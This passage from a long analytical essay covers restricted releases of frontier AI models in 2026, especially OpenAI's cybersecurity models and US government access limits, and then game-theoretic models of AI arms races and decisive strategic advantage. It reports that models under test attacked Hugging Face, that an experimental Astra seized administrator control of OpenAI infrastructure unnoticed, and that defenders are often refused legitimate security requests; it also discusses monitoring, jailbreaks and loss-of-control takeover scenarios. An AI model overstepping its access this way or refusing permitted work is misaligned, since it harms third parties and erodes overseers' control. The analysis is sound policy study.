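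OpenAI tested how often each version completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* gives the results:

| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model | 57.3% |
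| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference here, so most of the refusals probably come from the model's own training. OpenAI intends Daybreak Blue for other work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks.

A model's completion rate depends on both its skill and how often it refuses. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports two later OpenAI tests that help to separate these factors. In a test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% and the general model GPT-6 Astra scored 32%, so the specialist had a moderate advantage in skill. In a test of breaking into computers remotely, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test can have had only about 20. The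 second result shows how much OpenAI permits each model to do, but it is little evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra could have done the tasks.

### The June restrictions

Governments can also reserve a model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which federal officials could examine the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before their release. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the order was voluntary for developers and that the arrangements were still unfinished at the end of June. Officials had grown more worried since Anthropic warned earlier that year that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could use.

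Around 12 June, days after Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the administration barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline.

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the administration's request, offered it only to about 20 customers whom officials had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default and that it expected a broader release within weeks. Hours later Anthropic announced that the government would let it supply Mythos 5 again, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. The government may have thought it less risky to give a few trusted users a dangerous model than to give everyone a safer one, but it did not publish a test that would let outsiders judge whether that was right.

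OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after its restricted launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the same day, rates the model High for cybersecurity, one level below the highest, Critical.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials, without any law or process, were choosing which companies could use the newest model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable 5. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology and science advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive for alarming Washington but conceded that there was "some truth" in the warnings about Mythos.

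Later reviews were less disruptive. GPT-6 Astra went through the voluntary process before its September launch, and Sam Altman said officials asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. But the June directive had shown that Washington could cut off foreign users of an American model within days, as it could with GPS. If a public advisor ran on one country's servers, that country's government could cut off foreign users in the same way.

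### Did GPT-6.2 put the reserved abilities on sale?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to paying customers on 17 November. PYMNTS claimed that Astra and Sol put "comparable capabilities on open sale" two weeks after OpenAI had called them too risky for general release. It also claimed that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders.

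OpenAI's assessment supports part of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI calls the two models its most capable released models for cybersecurity and rates both Critical, the same level as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also tested whether its models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The test results don't include GPT-6 Cyber, so the claim that the new models are "comparable" to it is plausible but unproven.

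The public versions, however, do not give customers all of this skill. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), which summarises the system card, reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on riskier requests. The company admitted that the limits block some legitimate vulnerability research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. At launch, only a small group with Daybreak Red approval could use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals.

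GPT-6 Astra had already been restrictive. Its public version could review code and patch flaws, but OpenAI said it would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows how an attack would work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). So the private margin in cybersecurity grew in November because the underlying model became more skilled while the public version became less helpful, as civilian GPS did in 1990.

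PYMNTS was therefore wrong about what OpenAI put on sale, but its advice to banks is reasonable. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting jailbreaks, which trick a model into breaking its rules. OpenAI adjusted the limits in response, but Mowshowitz thinks this only partly solved the problem. An attacker who jailbreaks GPT-6.2 also gets a more skilled model than one who jailbreaks GPT-6 Astra.

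### Models that stay inside the company

A developer always has its newest model before its customers do. The Next Web reports that on 7 August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. The first cybersecurity customers got it on 3 September, 27 days after the delay. OpenAI's staff had it for longer than that, since they had to build and test it before deciding to delay it.

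Epoch's general index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a 27-day delay amounts to only about 1 point. The delay also looks minor under the earlier formula for research speed. If capability doubles every four months, a rival using a 27-day-old model works at 86% of the speed of a developer with the newest one.

Both calculations assume smooth progress, but some abilities arrive suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model OpenAI was selling in August, never solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated attack, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every complete run. In August, therefore, OpenAI had an ability for that kind of work that it was not selling to anyone.

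Outsiders know even less about the mathematics model. OpenAI published the model's results but did not release it, so other mathematicians could check the proofs but could not use the model on their own problems. Outsiders also cannot work out how long OpenAI's lead lasted without knowing when the company finished training the model.

Keeping a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still do harm while its developer tests it. In July, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Yeni Şafak reports that an experimental version of Astra also gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and staff did not notice immediately.

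OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before letting its own staff use the model more widely in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI tested how the model behaved and better isolated its research environments. It also built a system called Control Room to monitor the model's tasks and stop them if necessary. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for these steps but doubts that they would be enough when it mattered most.

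### How long each reservation lasted

The table counts the days until ordinary customers could pay for something comparable.

| Model | Who had access | Who decided | Days until the public could buy something comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved users; after 26 June, a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers | Anthropic, then the US government | About 30 to 60 for AI research, when Claude Opus 5 came out |
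| Claude Fable 5 | Nobody outside Anthropic, from about 12 June | US government | At least 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved customers | US government, with OpenAI's agreement | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and its testers | OpenAI | At least 27 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI | 12 for broadly similar skill; still reserved after 27 for help with the riskiest requests |
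| The mathematics model | OpenAI | OpenAI | Unknown |

General models therefore reached paying customers within weeks, regardless of who imposed the delay. Free users wait longer. Users on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest paid plan had no access to GPT-6 Astra at launch, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. For them, the public baseline was a weaker chatbot or an open-weight model.

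Specialist cyber models are different because OpenAI replaces each one before the public gets it. GPT-5.6-Cyber appeared 32 days after the public release of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Cyber appeared 63 days after the first customers got GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Cyber appeared 15 days after GPT-6.2. In its 2 December announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026), OpenAI offered early access only to eligible customers.

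Access to older specialist models widens, but only among vetted customers. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer on 5 November, 87 days after the model first appeared. By early December, eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service could also use GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red.

### Does the head start help defenders?

OpenAI argues that reserving these models lets vetted defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools at scale, and some results support this. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. It also produced working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) notes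 that Mozilla has released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws.

The Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, whose figure The Vanguard USA repeats in *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,270 per working exploit, which many criminal groups could afford if they had the model.

The UK institute thinks open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, so the head start may last only months. A flaw also stays dangerous until users install the fix. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was, and the Chrome test suggests a strong model can often turn a disclosed flaw into an attack, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to install fixes within hours. Reserved access is much more useful to organisations that can do this than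 to those that take months.

A company also has to decide how many defenders to give access to its model. OpenAI opened an earlier specialist model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of vetted defenders a week after Anthropic announced a much more tightly controlled programme for its Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. More members can fix more software, but each one adds an account that an attacker could steal. OpenAI has tried to reduce this risk by making individual Daybreak members log in with a physical security key.

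Many defenders complain that the limits restrict their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models from several companies often refuse their requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

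OpenAI's own figures support the complaint when testers need to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Daybreak Blue gives them almost as little help with this as the public model does. The complaint is weaker for code review and malware analysis, which Daybreak Blue is meant to allow.

Defenders can match attackers' tools by downloading the same open-weight models, but OpenAI's refusals deny them better ones. The lead of the best closed models on Epoch's cyber index suggests that this is a substantial loss. Equal tools may not be enough for a defender, who has to find every important flaw while an attacker needs only one. A ban on Chinese models, which the White House has hinted at, would leave American defenders even worse off.

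OpenAI has responded by giving more defenders access. In December it offered up to $25 million in credits, at $50,000 each, to companies in essential services that use its Daybreak models through Amazon. That would cover at most 500 companies, far fewer than the number of organisations an attacker with an open-weight model could reach.

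## Would states keep racing if everyone had the same advisor?

When the US government cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it treated a commercial AI model as a matter of national security. Governments that see AI this way may race to dominate their rivals, or only because they fear that a rival will dominate them. A public advisor could reassure governments that race out of fear without stopping those that want to dominate.

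Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how fear alone can start an arms race. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, which is the security dilemma. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any other country's coast. Two states can therefore arm against each other even if both would prefer that neither did.

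### Fear and ambition as payoffs

Suppose that two states can each hold back or race to build AI stronger than the public baseline. These invented numbers show what one of them gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | −20 |
| State races | 8 | 4 |

This state has no wish to dominate, since it prefers joint restraint (10) to racing alone (8). Jervis compares such states to hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who each run after a rabbit if they doubt the others. If the state thinks that its rival will hold back with probability p, it does better to hold back too when

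10p − 20(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 92%. Being left behind is so bad that even a small doubt makes the state race.

Suppose a public advisor protects whoever falls behind, raising the payoff for falling behind from −20 to 0. The state then holds back if p is above 67%.

The same change would not stop an ambitious state. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so more trust would not help. The advisor would have to bring the 12 below 10 by making rivals so capable that a lead over them gains little. Protecting the laggard may help, because a country that can defend itself is also harder to dominate.

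American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. A good public advisor would strengthen the case for patience in the same argument about AI, but only if officials believed the advisor protected them.

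### When a shared advisor would reduce fear

Jervis thinks fear depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose one state spends $100 million on weapons, and each state can restore its safety for half of what the other just spent. The rival spends $50 million, the first state answers with $25 million, and the total never exceeds $200 million. If restoring safety instead costs one and a half times as much, the responses are $150 million, then $225 million, and they keep growing.

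A public advisor would calm rivals if it helped defenders more than attackers. In cybersecurity, whether it did would depend on how quickly defenders installed fixes.

Leaders can also misjudge the balance between attack and defense. Before 1914, European governments believed that attack had the advantage, so they spent heavily on arms and felt pressure to strike first. In the war, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. A government that wrongly believed a small private margin would let one state overwhelm another might race just as hard as one that was right.

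It also matters whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis combines this with the balance between attack and defence:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell the two apart | "Doubly dangerous" | Fear remains, but all may be able to feel safe |
| Rivals can tell the two apart | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | "Doubly stable" |

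A general-purpose AI model can plan a defence or an attack, so having one does not show which a state intends. Seeing what a rival is building would still help. Jervis argues that inspection can relieve immediate worries and warn of later dangers, though it cannot guarantee that a rival's intentions will never change. A public advisor does not provide this visibility, because states still do not know how far a rival's capability is above the baseline.

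### Racing and pacing in one model

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may happen that would permanently end the profits of both. Until then, a firm earns

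exp(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The firm gains more from its own progress when α is larger, and loses more from its rival's progress when β is larger.

In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Two cutoffs then follow:

1. Suppose that the leader slows to the threshold's speed for one unit of time. It gives up 1 − g units of capability, which lowers the logarithm of its profit by (1 − g)α.
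2. In return, it avoids a disaster risk of λ. Slowing down therefore pays when λ is above (1 − g)α, even if the other firm keeps racing.
3. If the other firm slows down too, the leader gets back (1 − g)β. Slowing down together pays when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 1 and 0.5:

| Rate of disaster (λ) | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
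| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

Pacing here means keeping the frontier at the safety threshold. In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At λ = 0.9, each firm's payoff, as a multiple of its starting rate of profit, is 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. Both firms prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead slows down until its rival catches up, and both then race. The firm that slowed down gets 0.340, so it would have done better to race from the start.

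Pacing also has limits in the most dangerous range. Firms that start too far above the threshold may race anyway, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety work to catch up.

The model has no public baseline, but one could change any of the three parameters. These calculations show the effect of each change at λ = 0.6:

| Effect of a public advisor | α | β | g | Cutoffs | What can last |
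|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| A firm gains less from its own progress | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | Racing or pacing |
| A firm loses less from its rival's progress | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 and 1 | Only racing |
| Safety work speeds up | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | Only pacing |

In the third row, protecting firms from each other makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict Jervis. Firms that do each other little harm can both profit from rapid growth, so they gain less by slowing down together. Jervis's frightened states want to keep what they have, whereas these firms always want to grow. A public advisor is therefore more likely to calm a government that wants only security than one that also wants the wealth and influence that better AI would bring.

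States also have different things to lose from Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier if the firms cared about the harm to society, as a government should. But the model leaves out domination by a rival, which may be the outcome governments fear most.

### A secret margin

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a deployment lag, the delay between developing a capability and releasing it. A firm can agree to pace, race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. The longer the lag, the more this pays. With the same parameters and λ = 0.9, their formula gives:

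| Deployment lag, in the model's units of time | Payoff from cheating | Payoff from pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing can last only if the lag is 0.61 or less. At λ = 0.6 the limit is 0.09, so pacing can withstand much less secrecy when the danger is milder. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last at any lag, because a firm would not want to race even if it knew nobody would notice.

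Openness helps here because firms can respond to each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, and openness usually increases the danger.

A secret margin above a public baseline creates the same problem as the deployment lag. Suppose two governments agree to stay level with the public advisor, and one privately builds something better. Its rival can keep testing the public advisor without learning anything about the private one. In the model, a secret capability always becomes known after the lag, because a firm earns nothing from it until deployment. An intelligence agency could use an AI system for years without releasing it, so governments might face a much longer lag than companies do.

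The model also assumes that hidden systems are harmless until release, but models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. If hidden systems are dangerous from the start, a cheater takes on some of the risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research.

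### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then find three dangers that a racing state would have to overcome:

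- **War.** A rival that expects to lose everything has reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. The leader could avoid this if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then it would have no one to race. It could hide the project, but data centres and their power use are hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.
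- **Loss of control.** A system that can defeat every army is the worst one to lose control of. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved extremely fast, which leaves little time to learn how to control it.
- **Power at home.** The few people who controlled such a system could overpower their own country's institutions too. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that it was meant to protect.

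A public advisor affects the first assumption of this argument. If everyone could consult the same superintelligence and nobody could build a better one, no state would gain a decisive advantage, so neither the case for racing nor the trap would apply. If a private lead over the public advisor could still be decisive, both would apply to the race for that lead.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust problem like the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give states enough confidence to hold back.

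The 11% depends on the payoffs they chose. In the earlier example, where being left behind is far worse than a race between equals, the figure was 92%. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a race between equals would also end in war, lost control or one side's victory, so its payoff should not be much better than that of being left behind.

A defender of racing can accept all three dangers and still object that a state cannot choose mutual restraint on its own. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control, the United States races.

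A public advisor could reverse that choice. Suppose China would also lose control 10% of the time, so the 20% consists of 2 points of lost control and 18 points of Chinese dominance. To bring the total risk of waiting below 10%, the advisor would have to protect the United States in more than 56% of the cases where China would otherwise dominate.

The case also assumes that China's choice does not depend on America's. If China would stop when the United States stopped, waiting would be much safer than the 20% implies. Whether China would stop depends on whether it races out of fear or ambition, and the United States may not know which. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security rather than expansion. Jervis cites as a warning Britain's policy in the 1930s, which treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances and "helped destroy Europe". A government that wants only security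 today also cannot bind its successors.

### What governments say and do

Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. They noted at the time that the proposal had not yet had much influence on policy, and that most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead.

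President Trump defends that lead openly. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, he said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Outside estimates from late 2026 put the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, about three to seven months behind the best public closed ones. Trump may have been counting unreleased models, and a hidden lead of that kind makes pacing hard. Or he may have been exaggerating, which could still frighten a rival that believed him.

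Leaders of several AI companies take a different view. Dario Amodei called that month for the industry to pace the frontier, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him.

Still, Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about dangers they share. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that they agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI. The September summit added a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the White House promised another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

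Such a channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest that one government might notify the other if an AI agent accidentally broke into foreign computers or shut down a hospital. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. One of the analysts, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

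US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China also planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Sharing these methods could make both countries' models safer, but it would not reveal how a secret model scored.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Bessent recounts in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement limits how armies may use AI but not how capable they may make it. On the same day, a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The rule may slow China down, but it also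 gives Beijing another reason to fear being left behind.

China publicly favors something closer to a shared baseline. In 2025, Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation and called for AI to become a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. Xi's proposal also suits a country that is behind in AI, since the leading country would have more to give away.

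China is also funding its own AI industry. Its state fund backs open-weight developers, which raise the baseline for everyone and make China less dependent on American companies. Other governments might keep funding national models even if they had no wish to get ahead, because they feared losing access to an American advisor, as Europe feared losing access to GPS when it built Galileo.

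## How large must a private margin be to confer dominance?

Governments fear a rival's lead most if it would let the rival dominate. Bostrom sets a very high bar for dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes his definition of a decisive strategic advantage: advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". By this definition, neither a company that wins most of the chatbot market nor a state that could defeat each of its neighbours separately, but not all of them together, has a decisive strategic advantage.

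In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the necessary lead depends on the speed of the takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects may go through it side by side. In past technology races, the runner-up was often a few months to a few years behind. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. According to Productivity Readers' summary of *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom thinks a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have enough time to stop the rest.

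A lead of months would be enough only if three things were true together:

1. The lead lasts longer than its owner needs to turn it into power.
2. The advantage outweighs everything else that rivals have, such as people, money, factories and weapons.
3. Rivals who use the public baseline still cannot defend themselves.

A laboratory that designs a better weapon gains little if everyone can get an equally good design before its factory opens. Even if the factory opens in time, rivals may have so many more weapons that the better design doesn't matter, or defences that can hold off even the strongest army.

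### Turning a lead into power

*The Polarity Problem*, a paper on whether one AI system or several would end up in control, starts from a comparison of how quickly the first powerful system gains power and how soon the second one appears. A public baseline limits how long the second can take, because once the baseline's lag behind the leader has passed, everyone has a model as good as the leader's current one.

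Forethought describes an extreme case in which one company outgrows the world economy. The company has a monopoly on frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. It then has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If its machines can build more machines and double their number every month, after nine doublings the company has $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world.

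Catching up with rivals who have R times as much takes log₂R doublings, so

required doubling time = length of the lead ÷ log₂R

With R = 400, the company needs 8.6 doublings:

| Length of the lead | The company's capital must double every |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 days |
| 9 months | 32 days |
| 2 years | 2.8 months |
| 8.6 years | 1 year |

Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrived, as in the last row. It later added that much faster doubling is more plausible if the company first uses AI to improve its own software very rapidly. The company would also have to persuade its government not to intervene while it built more industry than every country on Earth.

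People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would shorten these times dramatically. Carl Shulman's *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) argues that if AI could rapidly improve itself, a state slightly ahead might gain an overwhelming military advantage, so states would have reason both to race and to agree on limits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that billions of automated scientists and engineers could make decades of military progress very quickly. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as a case where a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was decisive.

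By a rough calculation from that example, AI would have to make military research 60 to 90 times as fast as it is now to open up a lead of 20 to 30 years during a four-month lag. Kwa's estimates for AI research at Anthropic in mid-2026 were all below twice as fast. Those estimates are far short of the required speed, but they are consistent with fast-takeoff theories, which predict an abrupt rise once AI can do the whole job. Turning the designs into weapons would also take factories and time.

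Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine reasons to doubt that AI would make economies grow explosively, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive and considers explosive growth plausible, but concludes that nobody should be highly confident in it. Physical bottlenecks, one of the questions it leaves open, matter more for dominance than for growth, because a country whose explosive growth is delayed by two years still becomes rich but may lose its lead in the meantime.

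A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of "years definitely, months maybe", as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. He argues that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, too slowly to help rivals during an intelligence explosion. A public advisor would weaken this argument, since its operator could update it for everyone at once. But people would still need time to act on its answers, and the operator could delay the update.

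### Making up for numbers with quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a small force must be to beat a large one. Suppose A fighters face B fighters. Each fighter on the first side removes α opponents an hour, and each on the second removes β. The first side then loses βB fighters an hour, and the second loses αA.

1. Because A is shrinking by βB an hour, αA² falls by 2αA × βB an hour.
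2. Because B is shrinking by αA an hour, βB² falls by 2βB × αA an hour, which is the same amount.
3. The difference between αA² and βB² therefore never changes, and the side with the larger of the two wins.

Under Lanchester's square law, 100 fighters need more than nine times the quality of their opponents to beat 300, because 300² is nine times 100². The numbers are squared because tripling a side's size triples the number of people shooting and cuts the fire each of them faces to a third. With 16 times the quality, the 100 would win with 66 left.

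The smaller side needs a quality advantage of nine to break even only if the 300 fight together. If they arrive in three groups of 100, it breaks even with an advantage of three. Of its 100 fighters, 82 survive the first group and 58 survive the second, and those 58 and the third group destroy each other. So whether rivals cooperate can matter as much as the size of the private margin. Real battles fit the law only loosely, but the disadvantage of dividing one's forces does not depend on the exact exponent.

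Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical analogies to argue that one project could dominate even if AI improved gradually. He was responding to the objection that rivals would stay close to the leader and could combine against it. He later said that his argument contained a big mistake. But the objection has a weakness too, because the second to tenth strongest countries could usually defeat the strongest if they combined, and they rarely do.

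The Spanish conquests in the Americas show the effect of allies. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader cites Cortés and Pizarro as cases of a few hundred men with better technology defeating empires of millions. Others reply that disease helped the Spaniards and that many local people who resented their rulers joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could also recruit human factions. This is a fair answer, but it means that better technology alone did not defeat the empires.

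The Gulf War crudely fits the square law. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as entrenched defenders, according to Aschenbrenner, and the coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. Under the square law, an attacker needs nine times the quality to make up for lacking a three-to-one advantage, and 25 times to make up for lacking five to one. The coalition had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before its ground attack, so its ground troops did not have to provide all of that quality themselves.

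Chess has a more precise measure of quality. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and a player who is D points ahead expects to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. If we ignore draws, this is the chance of winning. What a lead is worth then depends on how many contests one has to win:

| Rating lead | Chance of winning one contest | Chance of winning ten in a row | Chance of winning more than half of 100 |
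|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 1% | Over 99% |
| 200 points | 76% | 6% | Almost 100% |
| 400 points | 91% | 39% | Almost 100% |

A trading firm that makes thousands of small bets only needs to win most of them, so a 100-point lead could make it rich. But a state that wants to disarm every rival at once has to succeed every time, and even with a 400-point lead it would probably fail at least once in ten attempts.

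Chess engines also show how much missing material skill can make up for. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and started each with a handicap such as a missing pawn. Nakamura drew three and lost the fourth. A version of Leela Chess Zero trained to play without one knight has since won most of its fast games against grandmasters. By the usual count, a knight is worth 3 of the 39 points of material that each side starts with, so Leela gave up about 8% of its material. A king cannot deliver checkmate on its own, so no amount of skill can make up for losing all the other pieces.

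An AI project may start with a tiny share of the world's resources. One estimate in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* was that a team with a $1 billion budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. It would produce $10 trillion, a tenth of a $100 trillion economy. Today's leading technology companies start with far more resources. Four of them planned to spend a combined $725 billion or so in 2026, an average of about $180 billion each. A company spending that much would need roughly a 550-fold rise to match $100 trillion.

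Another commenter objected that the project would need only to overpower the world's armies, or to steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano replied that governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than to lose their own to it. He thought the main danger was a sudden change in what counts as a resource. If research by AI systems abruptly became the most valuable thing in the economy, a company that held 0.01% of the world's wealth could end up with 90%.

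### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also become dominant without fighting. Economies have recently grown at fairly steady rates, so a country with eight times the output of another tends to keep that ratio. Forethought argues that this could change if AI and robots did all the work. Output would then pay for more robots, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. It uses the formula

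Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is the same for everyone. Suppose one country has 60% of world output, everyone else has 40%, and k is 1/6000 per year:

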